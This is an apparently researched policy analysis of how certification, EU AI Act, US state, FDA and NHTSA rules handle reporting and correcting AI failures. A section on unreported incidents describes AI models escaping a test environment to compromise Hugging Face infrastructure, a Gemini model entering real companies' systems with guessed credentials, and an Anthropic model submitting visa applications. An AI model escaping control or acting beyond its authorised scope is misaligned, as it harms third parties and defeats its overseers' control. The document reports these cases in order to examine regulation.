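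The Dutch accreditation body, RvA, objected to this treatment of minor nonconformities in a 2018 exchange that European Accreditation published. A company's management review had left out two topics that ISO 9001 requires. The company added them to its template for use the following year and received its certificate in the meantime. RvA argued that the certifier had just shown that the company did not meet every requirement. The reply was that the standard deliberately allows conditional closure for minor cases.

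Schellman, a certification body, keeps a nonconformity open if the client sends an acceptable plan and evidence of correction but no evidence of remediation. ANAB, a US body that accredits certifiers, accepts a plan alone in some cases for its own findings against them (*Management Systems Accreditation Manual*, 2021).

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for certifiers that audit AI management systems. Judging by the table of contents of the standard, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), most of the additions concern auditors' technical competence and audit length. The clauses on conducting audits and deciding on certification share a single page, so the general rules on closing nonconformities probably apply largely unchanged.

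### A corrected failure as evidence of conformity

Certification thus already treats evidence of correction as evidence of conformity. An auditor who finds that an organisation broke a requirement can still recommend a certificate once the organisation shows that it has dealt with the failure or, if the failure is minor, credibly promises to do so.

The best defence of this practice is that AI systems and their surroundings keep changing. A test result applies to one version of a model and one group of patients, and a software update or a new care home nearby can make it obsolete within weeks. An organisation that reliably notices and repairs errors offers some protection against problems that no test has covered yet. If certifiers turned away every organisation with a past failure, they would favour those that looked least hard for failures. Auditors also see internal records that patients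 never will, and people who did not carry out the audit decide whether to grant the certificate. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains that technical experts may help auditors assess an AI system against its evaluation criteria.

Critics object that the certificate covers the process, not the product. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, accept that it can serve as evidence of due care in a negligence claim, but not that it shows any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. According to *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), it also doesn't automatically mean compliance with the EU's AI Act. The certifiers' own rules support the objection. A certified vendor may not put the certification mark on its triage model or imply that anyone has certified the model. Certifying the model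 would require a separate product certification scheme.

Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026), in *CEDAR-42001*, tried to measure the gap between conformity and assurance. They broke clauses 4 to 10 into 159 audit questions and applied them to a fictional operator of autonomous vehicles. For each question, they recorded whether the operator conformed and scored how well it carried out, monitored and improved the practice. The operator conformed on 89.9% of the audit entries, but only 34.3% of those reached the high-assurance category. Under other definitions of that category, the share ranged from 22.4% to 46.2%. These figures show that an organisation can conform even when its practices are weak, but because the operator is fictional, they don't measure how often this happens in real organisations.

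The objection is right about what the certificate covers, but the certificate can still be evidence about a model. Certification covers the organisation's ability to achieve its own objectives, so its value as evidence depends on those objectives. If the hospital requires an F1 score of 0.70 in every age group, older patients can learn something about the model from an audited record of meeting that requirement. They can learn almost nothing from the same certificate if the hospital requires only an overall score.

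Patients usually can't find out which kind of requirement a certificate is based on. A certifier has to confirm on request whether a certificate is valid and what activities it covers, but it keeps its audit findings confidential unless the client agrees to release them. A hospital buying a model, however, can ask the vendor for its performance requirements and its closed nonconformities before signing a contract.

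### What certified organisations do in practice

No known study from 2025 or 2026 tracks what certified organisations do with their nonconformities. Evidence on adoption "remains thin", according to *LAAF* (2026), because accredited certification began only in 2024 and 2025. Some relevant data may exist, since *CORTEX* (2025) cites empirical studies by Mazzinghy et al. and Ranjbar et al. in its discussion of the standard.

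The closest thing to a case study is *TVS Sidekick* (2025), on an AI assistant at the logistics company TVS SCS UK. The company mapped the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 onto its existing management systems, especially the one for information security, and defined metrics for monitoring the assistant. The paper shows how a company can set up the procedure, but not what happens when the assistant keeps making the same mistake. To find that out, researchers would need corrective action records from many certified organisations. They could then count how many nonconformities concerned a model's outputs and how many concerned missing paperwork, and check whether the same errors came back after auditors had closed the nonconformities.

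## Laws that require monitoring, reporting and corrective action

Unlike ISO/IEC 42001 certification, which is voluntary, the EU's AI Act of 2024 is legally binding. Its most detailed requirements are for systems that it classes as high-risk. These include the systems listed in Annex III, such as AI for recruitment, credit scoring and emergency patient triage. The hospital's admission model probably counts as triage. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or places it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. Here the vendor is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

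A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. California and New York have also passed reporting laws, but only for developers of the most capable models.

### Following one error through the EU AI Act

Suppose the hospital is in Belgium and buys a new version of its triage model in early 2028, when the main duties for such systems should apply. The new version underrates patients over 65 and isn't legally a medical device. If it were one, the vendor would report harm to patients under the EU's device rules, and only breaches of fundamental-rights law under the AI Act.

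Under Article 12, the model must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The deployer must keep those logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The logs would show an 80-year-old's low score but not whether she needed a bed, so the hospital would have to match them with its admission records. Using six months of matched records instead of one would reduce the margin of error on the share of these patients that the model catches from about eight percentage points to about three.

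*Article 72* also requires the vendor to have a monitoring plan and a system that "actively and systematically" collects and analyses performance data for as long as the model is in use. *Recital 155*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists timely corrective action as one purpose of this monitoring.

The vendor uses the data to check that the model still meets the Act's requirements. One requirement is an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The Act does not define this level, so the vendor largely chooses the figure, much as an organisation does under ISO/IEC 42001. However, the vendor must declare its accuracy metrics in the instructions for use and, where appropriate, describe how well the model performs for particular groups. If the instructions give a figure for patients over 65, the vendor and the hospital can both check the model's performance on those patients against it.

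The hospital monitors the model using those instructions. If it has reason to think that the model may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff use it as instructed, it must suspend use and tell the vendor and the national market surveillance authority without undue delay. NIST only suggests that organisations be able to switch a system off, whereas a European hospital would sometimes have to do it. The rule is rather blunt, because it refers to suspending "the use of that system". Having a senior nurse review every patient over 65 might protect patients just as well, but probably wouldn't count as suspension.

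Now suppose that a doctor sends the 80-year-old home partly because of her low score, and she dies. This may be a "serious incident". The Act uses that term for an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
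- serious harm to property or the environment

The word "indirectly" matters here because the doctor made the final decision. The hospital must immediately inform the vendor, then the importer or distributor and the authority. Article 73 requires the vendor to report the death as soon as it establishes or suspects that the model caused it, and no later than 10 days after learning of the incident. For most other serious incidents, the limit is 15 days. The first report can be incomplete. If the hospital can't reach the vendor, the hospital must report the death itself.

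This procedure suits a single event better than a pattern. In one month of the earlier example, the model missed 70 of the 150 older patients who needed a bed. Many of them might have been admitted anyway because a doctor disagreed with the score. The vendor has to report the pattern as a serious incident only if someone comes to serious harm or the pattern breaches a law that protects fundamental rights. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) confirms that providers have no duty to report lesser incidents.

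Under *Article 20*, a provider that has reason to think its system doesn't conform to the Act must immediately make it conform, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, even if no serious incident has occurred. Withdrawal stops the vendor from supplying the model to new customers, while a recall takes it out of service at hospitals that already have it. If the model also presents a risk, the vendor must immediately investigate the causes with the hospital that reported the problem, and tell the authority what it has done. Participants in NIST's workshop had asked who is responsible for remedying incidents, and for high-risk systems the Act makes the provider mainly responsible.

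The authority can act if the vendor doesn't. Anyone, including a group like Disabled American Veterans, can complain to it under Article 85. Under *Article 79*, an authority with sufficient reason to think a system presents a risk must evaluate it, paying particular attention to vulnerable groups. If it finds a breach, it orders the vendor to correct, withdraw or recall the model within at most 15 working days. The correction must cover every affected copy on the EU market. If the vendor's action isn't "adequate", the authority must restrict or ban the model in its own country.

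Fifteen working days is enough time to adjust a threshold or return to an earlier version, but rarely enough to add chronic illnesses to a triage form, collect new data and retrain a model. Epic took four years to replace its sepsis model. Many of these orders would therefore probably lead to withdrawal or restricted use first and a proper repair later.

The authority can also act against a high-risk system that meets every requirement but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. This power appears in Article 82 of Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act. A vendor therefore couldn't avoid an order by lowering its own threshold, as the hospital could avoid a nonconformity under ISO/IEC 42001.

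### Informing the authorities before altering the system

Article 73 requires the vendor to investigate a serious incident and take corrective action without delay. The vendor must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

Suppose the vendor's engineers retrain the triage model to test whether adding chronic illnesses eliminates the errors. If they overwrite the old parameters, nobody can later run the 80-year-old's record through the model that scored her. Even a small change, such as a new threshold, could destroy evidence if nobody recorded the old setting.

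The vendor has to inform the authorities but doesn't need their permission, so it could start retraining the same day it sends the notice. The restriction also applies to investigations rather than corrections, though engineers who test a repair are often doing both. A careful vendor would have the hospital suspend the model. It would then copy the parameters, settings and logs, notify the authority, and experiment only on the copy. Because the original would be intact, the vendor could argue that the restriction doesn't apply.

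This is harder when a product depends on another company's model. The hospital's history-taking chatbot might use a language model that the model's developer hosts and updates on its own schedule, so the chatbot's provider could lose the faulty version without changing anything itself. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends a more direct rule, under which lawmakers would specify which data developers of the most capable models must preserve.

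### When a repair makes a new system

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider checks it against the Act's requirements in a conformity assessment. Under *Article 43*, as worded before the 2026 amendments, a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment, even if only the hospital already using the system will use the new version.

A modification is substantial if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. Recital 128 gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example. Going back to an earlier version that has already passed an assessment probably wouldn't count. Recalibrating scores for older patients might not either, if the vendor had planned for it. Retraining the model on new inputs probably would count.

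Read literally, the definition of a substantial modification covers almost any successful repair that the vendor hadn't planned, because a repair that brings a model back into compliance affects its compliance. Regulators may not read it so strictly, but vendors still have a good reason to describe likely repairs in advance. For systems that continue to learn after release, Article 43 exempts changes that the provider has determined and documented beforehand.

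The new assessment is the closest the Act comes to requiring that a fix be verified. It covers all the requirements for high-risk systems, so it could reveal that a retrained model had improved for older patients but become worse for younger ones. But most providers of Annex III systems do the assessment themselves. The main exception is some biometric systems, which need an outside assessor. A smaller fix, such as a filter or a planned change of threshold, doesn't trigger a new assessment, even if it leaves the error in place.

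These rules also discourage hospitals from making their own repairs. Under Article 25, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, with all of a provider's duties. The hospital's analysts might be able to recalibrate the model for patients over 65 in a week, but if the change counted as substantial, the hospital would have to assess, document and monitor the modified model as a vendor would. Many hospitals would sensibly report the problem and wait. This keeps responsibility with the company that can retrain the model, but it may delay the repair for older patients.

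### Delayed dates and draft templates

Much of this procedure doesn't apply yet. According to the National Law Review, the first substantive amendment to the Act entered into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before most high-risk duties were due to begin. It postponed the duties in Articles 12, 20 and 26 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts.

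The amendment didn't delay Articles 72, 73 and 79, which are in a different chapter that has applied since 2 August 2026. The *Article 73* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same date for incident reporting. On paper, providers of high-risk systems must therefore start reporting serious incidents 16 months before Article 20 requires them to correct nonconforming systems, although Article 73 itself calls for corrective action after a report.

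The reporting duty probably has little practical effect for now. Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is among the delayed provisions, so a provider could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet. The monitoring duty in Article 72 is similarly limited, because providers must check their systems against requirements that don't apply until December 2027. Authorities have more scope to act, because Article 79 covers any AI system that presents a risk, but they also have few requirements to enforce at present.

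The Commission's supporting documents are also late. The original Act provided for a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026. The amended version provides only for guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027. Providers of Annex III systems would then have three months to use the guidance before their main duties begin.

The guidance on serious incidents was due by 2 August 2025. The European Commission published a draft and a report form that September, and took comments until 7 November. No final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), lets a provider file an initial report, follow-ups and a final report. It also has a field for the "manufacturer awareness date of reportability", which is product-safety language.

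From 2 December 2027, some deployers, including public bodies, must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it and update the assessment if relevant elements change. The Commission is taking comments on a draft template for this assessment until 15 January 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

The transitional rules for older systems could discourage repairs. Under Article 111, the Act will cover high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates only if their designs change significantly afterwards. A vendor that redesigned a faulty 2026 triage model to serve older patients better would therefore take on every duty described above, but could stay outside the Act by leaving the model alone. The drafters had reason not to impose new rules on old products. The exemption ends in August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities,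 but a private hospital could use an unrepaired model for years without these duties ever applying to it.

### Reporting rules for the most capable models

The EU's duties for general-purpose models started earlier, on 2 August 2025, though providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The strictest duties apply to models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, the provider must track and document serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and report them without undue delay to the Commission's AI Office. The Commission has been able to fine these providers since August 2026.

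Article 55 doesn't define "undue delay", but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets deadlines. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the Code is voluntary, and that the Commission and the member states' AI Board accept it as a way to demonstrate compliance. The incident rules in Commitment 9 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter cover a model's whole life, including before release, and commit providers to corrective action as well as reporting.

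Under the Code, a provider sends an initial report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. The provider then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report describes the chain of events, the provider's response and the root cause, along with relevant patterns from the provider's monitoring, such as data on near misses.

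On 4 November 2025, the Commission published a report template that follows Commitment 9, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Code was still current in November 2026, when, Uuk reports, civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers called on EU leaders to enforce it fully.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

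The definition is narrow. It includes theft of a model's parameters and loss of control over a model, but only if someone dies or is injured. It also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, which means an event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

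An incident report under California's SB 53 must include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description in plain language and whether the incident involved internal use. It doesn't have to describe a cause or a repair. Separately, the law requires the largest developers to publish a framework that covers how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and the state can fine them up to $1 million per violation if they don't follow it. As with an ISO certificate, this requirement is more useful if the developer has made specific commitments.

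New York's RAISE Act isn't in force yet. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it along the lines of California's law. Under the terms announced then, it will take effect on 1 January 2027, and developers will have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it occurred.

### Triggers, deadlines and contents

In the table, "fix" means any repair or other corrective action.

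| Rule and start date | Trigger | Deadline | Required content | Must the report describe the fix? | Must anyone verify the fix? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26: deployer's warning (December 2027 for Annex III) | The system may present a risk, or has caused a serious incident | Without undue delay for a risk; immediately for a serious incident | Not specified | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 73: provider's incident report (August 2026) | Serious incident with at least a likely link to a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a breach of law that harms people across several countries | Not listed in the article; the report form is still a draft | The article doesn't say, but corrective action must follow the report | No; the authority must take suitable measures within 7 days |
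| AI Act, Article 20: provider's correction (December 2027 for Annex III) | Nonconformity; a notice to the authority if the system presents a risk | Immediately | Nature of the nonconformity and any corrective action | Yes, if the provider has taken action | Only after a substantial modification, and usually by the provider |
| AI Act, Article 79: authority's order (August 2026) | The authority finds that a system that presents a risk breaks the Act | 15 working days at most | An order, not a report | Not applicable | The authority must judge whether the action is adequate, but no test is set |
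| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice (August 2025) | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | Under the Code: first report in 2 to 15 days, updates every 4 weeks, final report within 60 days of resolution | Events, harm, the model's role, response and root cause | Yes | No; the AI Office may evaluate the model |
| California, SB 53 (January 2026) | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life or of serious injury | Date, reason it qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use | No | No |
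| New York, RAISE Act (January 2027) | Safety incident | 72 hours | Date, reason it qualifies, short description | No | No |

Among the laws covered here, only the EU's high-risk rules let an authority order the correction of an ordinary product such as a triage model. The state laws set short reporting deadlines but require nothing more about an incident once the developer has reported it.

### Why similar incidents may go unreported

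In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the public and the AI Office. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an October analysis for the legal site Lawfare, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the incident was reportable under EU law but that future incidents may not be. The Act's wording leaves at least two gaps in the reporting requirement.

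An incident counts as serious only if it leads to one of four harms. In September 2026 Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The model had found information online and guessed credentials that it treated as within the scope of the test. If a model enters a company's system, looks around and leaves without doing damage, it is hard to say which of the four harms has occurred, even though a slightly different model might have deleted the company's files. The Code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches could cover some of these cases, but only for companies that have signed the Code.

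The visa applications that an Anthropic model submitted in 2026 are an even clearer example. According to Hoefer, officials processed none of them, and the State Department said its systems were never compromised. The case therefore looks like a near miss, but the fault it revealed could have caused harm on another website.

The other gap concerns unreleased models, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, argues that this gap is structural, because models often escape control during internal tests. On this reading, a company could have to report an accident involving a released model but not the same accident involving its successor a month before launch.

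Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, disagrees and warns companies not to assume that in-house models are outside the Act. Recital 97 offers some support for this. It exempts a company's own model when the model is used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others, and when people's rights aren't affected, which suggests that internal use can sometimes fall within the Act. A model that breaks into another company's servers could well affect someone's rights, but recitals aren't binding, and the research exclusion is in the definition itself.

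The state laws leave similar gaps. According to GovAI, California officials said that the Hugging Face incident didn't meet their threshold, which is unsurprising because much of the definition depends on death or injury. GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Illinois partly covers this second group, as its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act includes development among its triggers, according to Huxiu.

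*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that companies now decide how, when and what to report after their models break out, and that governments want this to change. In the US, a White House task force has put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for developers to report incidents to the federal government.

### Should reporting laws leave the repair open?

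There is a good case for keeping reporting duties separate from repair. Initial reports are most useful when they arrive quickly, often before anyone knows the cause. If New York required a description of the fix within 72 hours, developers would have to guess, and some might delay deciding that an incident had occurred. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns against deadlines that don't allow for thorough analysis in its slides *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Its members would have to meet those deadlines, so they have an interest in longer ones, but the point is reasonable.

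Prescribing the repair could also make it unclear who is responsible. If an authority told the vendor to retrain its triage model and the new version then failed younger patients, the vendor could blame the authority. When the authority specifies only the result, the vendor remains responsible for achieving it. The vendor also usually knows the model far better than the authority does.

A report can be useful even if the company that files it fixes the problem poorly, because other developers may find the same weakness in their own models. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists preventing recurrence and judging whether safeguards work among the purposes of such reports. Hoefer argues that harms are easier to deal with when everyone works from the same factual record. But GovAI points out that the EU doesn't require developers to share lessons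 routinely across the industry. California's Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised summaries every year from 2027.

The counterargument is that reporting a fault does not fix it. Unless its own published framework promised more, a California developer can meet its duty by submitting a date, a reason and a few plain sentences, and leave its model unchanged. The people most likely to encounter the same fault again get at most a line in an annual summary from that report. The Frontier Model Forum itself advises governments not to assume that "reporting mandates substitute for response capability".

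The reports may also be a poor record of what went wrong, as the FDA's adverse-event reports on AI devices were. GovAI recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, which EU law doesn't require. It also suggests testing a safe harbour, which would protect companies from some penalties if they report early and candidly.

These arguments are easier to reconcile than they seem, because a law doesn't need to require everything in the first report. Under the Code, a provider can already report an incident within days, send updates as it continues its analysis, and describe the root cause and its response at the end. This answers the objection about rushed guesses without requiring any particular repair.

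GovAI would also require developers of frontier models to make plans to fix failures, and would have somebody follow up to make sure they carried out the changes. This would still leave the method open. Authorities would need time and technical staff who could tell a weak test from a strong one. Following up only on the most serious incidents would keep the work manageable.

The follow-up would also have to test whether the fix worked. Even the Code leaves this open. The final report is due within 60 days of the provider resolving the incident, but a provider that treats installing a fix as resolution can file the report before anyone knows whether the fix will last.

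## Regulators that specify the repair: medical devices, vehicles and banks

A US company that sells medical devices must check that the fix for an error worked and did no new harm before it can close the case. If a carmaker's recall seems to leave a defect in place, the US vehicle regulator can open a new investigation and demand data. The device and vehicle regulators both take the view that an authority with legal powers should prescribe how companies correct errors and then check the result. Bank supervisors came close to that view until April 2026, when they moved away from it.

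### Medical devices: the duty to check a fix

FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026) explains that, since 2 February 2026, the agency's quality rules for device makers have incorporated ISO 13485:2016, ISO's quality management standard for medical devices. US companies that used to follow this standard by choice now have to follow it by law.

The corrective action clause of ISO 13485, 8.5.2, has much the same steps as clause 10.2 of ISO/IEC 42001. It also requires the manufacturer to act without undue delay and to verify that the action doesn't harm the device's safety, performance or regulatory compliance.

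Suppose a company sells software that checks chest X-rays for collapsed lungs and moves suspected cases to the top of the radiologist's list. Hospitals complain that it misses some cases. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company would review whether its corrective action had reduced the misses. Under ISO 13485, it also has to check that the repaired software hasn't started missing collapsed lungs in other patients or raising too many false alarms.

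The FDA's previous regulation, from 1996, already required companies to verify or validate that a corrective action worked and did not harm the finished device. It put corrective and preventive action in one procedure, while ISO 13485 has a separate clause for each. Preventive action removes the cause of an error that could occur but hasn't. eLeaP's *The FDA's QMSR Deadline*, published by a seller of quality software, warns that FDA investigators may cite companies whose procedures still combine corrective and preventive action.

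FDA investigators check the records on site. The agency released its new inspection programme on 30 January 2026, three days before the rules took effect, according to Ropes & Gray's *A QMSR State of Mind* (2026). Investigators can now read internal audit reports and management reviews, which the old regulation let companies withhold. After an inspection, a company should expect to have 15 business days to send its written corrections and corrective action plans, according to IntuitionLabs. If the response is poor, the FDA can send a warning letter. It publishes these letters, whereas certifiers normally keep their findings confidential.

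A device maker also has less freedom to lower its own target than an organisation certified under ISO/IEC 42001. The FDA reviews evidence of how well most AI devices perform before they go on sale, and a later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness generally needs a new submission.

The rules are less prescriptive than they seem, because Clause 8.5.2 doesn't specify a test, a pass mark or a waiting period. A company could therefore verify its repair badly, and investigators might not notice, because they visit only some companies in a given year and read only a sample of the files.

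### A repair that the regulator reviews in advance

New submissions take time, which is a problem for machine learning models that companies may want to retrain often. A 2022 law lets the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. In the plan, the company describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes later without a new submission for each (Federal Register, 2024).

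The FDA published its final guidance in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The final text covers all AI in device software, while the draft covered only machine learning. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) found that the permitted changes and the required parts of a plan were much the same in both versions. A plan consists of a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment.

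The description of modifications lists specific changes that the company can test. The X-ray company might suspect that its software will do worse on portable X-rays, which staff take at the bedside of patients too ill to move, because it trained the model on few of them. It therefore plans one change, retraining the model with more portable images. Planned changes have to keep the device within its intended use, and this one would, because the software would still take in chest X-rays and flag possible collapsed lungs. The company also states whether updates will be automatic or manual, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

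The modification protocol covers data, retraining, performance evaluation and updates. The company describes where new images will come from, how radiologists will label them and how it will keep test images away from the engineers who train the model. It states which parts of the model retraining may change and sets pass marks for the evaluation in advance. The company also describes how it will deliver the update, inform users and monitor the new version.

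Suppose the plan requires the retrained model to catch at least 90% of collapsed lungs on portable X-rays. On X-rays from fixed machines, it may do no more than two percentage points worse than the old version. The company retrains the model and gets these results on 1,000 test images that show a collapsed lung:

| Type of X-ray | Images | Old version caught | New version caught | Pass mark in the plan | Result |
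|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portable | 400 | 336 (84.0%) | 372 (93.0%) | At least 90% | Pass |
| Fixed | 600 | 552 (92.0%) | 531 (88.5%) | At least 90%, two points below the old version | Fail |
| All | 1,000 | 888 (88.8%) | 903 (90.3%) | None | |

The retrained model fixes the error that hospitals complained about and catches more cases overall. But it also misses 21 more patients X-rayed on fixed machines, so the company can't release it under the plan. Some of the extra misses could be due to chance, but the company agreed to the limit beforehand, so it bears the risk that the test result is wrong. A company free to choose its test after seeing these results might have reported only the overall figure.

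In the impact assessment, the company describes the benefits and risks of each change and explains how the tests keep those risks acceptable. Here the change mostly benefits patients in intensive care, and the main risk is the one that the fixed-machine test detected. The company also has to consider the combined effect of planned changes. If it also planned to lower the alert threshold, both changes could increase false alarms, and the total might be too high even if each increase was tolerable.

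Of these regulators, the FDA comes closest to specifying how a company must verify a fix, through the change control plan. The FDA checks the test in advance, and the company then runs it. The company has to keep the results and an investigator can ask for them, but nobody outside the company necessarily sees them. The company could also retrain the model ten times and release whichever version passed. If it reused the same test images each time, that version would probably look better than it was, so the plan's rules on test data matter as much as its pass marks.

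Companies also have to foresee the repair before they know about the error. A plan to retrain on more portable X-rays doesn't help if the cause is something the X-ray doesn't show. The EU's rule on substantial modifications similarly favours repairs that the provider planned. If software failed in an unexpected way and the repair were significant, the company would need a new submission, and hospitals might have to restrict or switch off the software in the meantime.

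### What adverse event reports leave out

Whether companies start a repair depends partly on what hospitals tell them. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries linked to their devices to the FDA, normally within 30 days. They must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again. The malfunction requirement covers many near misses, which the EU's AI Act and the state laws on frontier models mostly leave out.

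The reports go into a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). The FDA had authorised 950 devices with AI or machine learning by August 2024, according to *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, which found much of the reported data missing or vague.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* merged all the reports that the FDA had published up to 31 August 2024 and searched them by manufacturer and device name. It sorted the problems into 27 broad categories, one of which covers software, and recorded whether each device had any reported problems in each category. This is a sensible way to use messy records, but it treats a device with one software report the same as one with 1,000. Counting the reports wouldn't solve this because, as *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical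 Device* explains, so many events may go unreported that researchers can't use MAUDE to work out how common any type of event is.

The database is therefore a poor way to check whether a repair worked. If reports about the X-ray software fell from 40 a year to 20 after an update, the software might have improved, or radiologists might have been reporting a smaller share of its misses. The FDA would also need to know how many X-rays the software had read each year.

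The definition of a malfunction causes another difficulty. A device malfunctions when it fails to meet its specifications or to perform as intended. If the X-ray software is known to miss about one collapsed lung in ten, a single miss is within its specification, and a radiologist who finds the missed case an hour later has little reason to report it. The software might be missing one in four at that hospital, but no single report would show this. Somebody has to compare results across many patients. A quality system that relies on complaints can therefore work well for a broken infusion pump but badly for a model that is less accurate in some settings.

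### Vehicles: the recall that NHTSA reopened

A US vehicle recall begins when the manufacturer or the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) decides that a vehicle has a safety defect. The manufacturer describes the defect and the remedy to NHTSA, notifies owners and makes the repair free of charge. NHTSA doesn't approve the repair in advance. Manufacturers often repair software defects over a wireless connection. The manufacturer then reports every quarter how many vehicles have received the repair.

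Tesla filed such a recall on 12 December 2023 for Autopilot, which steers a car within its lane and controls its speed while the driver supervises. NHTSA had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers seemed to have played a part. In its filing, Tesla accepted that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to the company, lists five changes in the remedy:

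- Drivers could choose to start Autopilot with a single pull. In that mode, an accidental turn of the wheel would cancel both the automatic steering and the cruise control, so the car would slow down noticeably.
- The car would check the driver's attention more strictly when approaching traffic controls off the highway.
- It would also monitor the driver more closely just after Autopilot started.
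- Drivers whom the system repeatedly caught not paying attention would lose Autopilot for a week.
- On two models, warnings would appear in larger type and higher on the screen.

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 98.8%, had the update by the end of 2025. Recalls that need a visit to a dealer seldom get near that figure. But it measures only how many cars received the update, not whether the update worked.

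NHTSA closed its original investigation on 25 April 2024 and on the same day opened a "recall query", an investigation into whether a recall was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites crashes in repaired cars and the agency's own tests as reasons. NHTSA had found 20 crashes in cars with the update installed. In nine of them the car had hit something in its path, and in six it had lost grip on a slippery road. In the other five, the driver had accidentally turned the wheel, which cancelled the automatic steering but left the cruise control on.

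The single-pull option was meant to prevent that last kind of crash, but it was off by default in cars already sold. Owners had to find it in a menu, and NHTSA's testers could change the setting while driving. The testers also covered the cabin camera and found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. After the recall, Tesla changed the sensitivity of the extra monitoring that follows the start of Autopilot, so NHTSA couldn't assume that the remedy it was testing would stay the same.

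With about two million cars on the road, some would have crashed even if the update had halved the risk, so twenty crashes don't prove that the remedy failed. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for the miles driven each week with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the update. It also asked how many drivers had the single-pull setting switched on, whether Tesla had predicted how many crashes each change would prevent, and why Tesla had altered any part of the remedy. Tesla was legally required to answer. With this information, NHTSA could compare crash rates before and after the update, which nobody can do with MAUDE.

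Another of NHTSA's questions concerned repairs that Tesla had left out of the recall. The company had released separate updates to reduce crashes on wet roads and in turning lanes, although NHTSA had raised both problems with it before the recall. A recall brings public filings, quarterly reports and possibly a query like this one, and companies can avoid these by treating a safety repair as a routine update. Rules that attach strict duties to one kind of repair therefore give companies an incentive to classify repairs as another kind.

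The query still seems to be open in early December 2026, more than two and a half years after it began. If NHTSA finds the remedy inadequate, it can order Tesla to do more. Until then, the 2023 remedy remains in place, along with any changes Tesla has made since.

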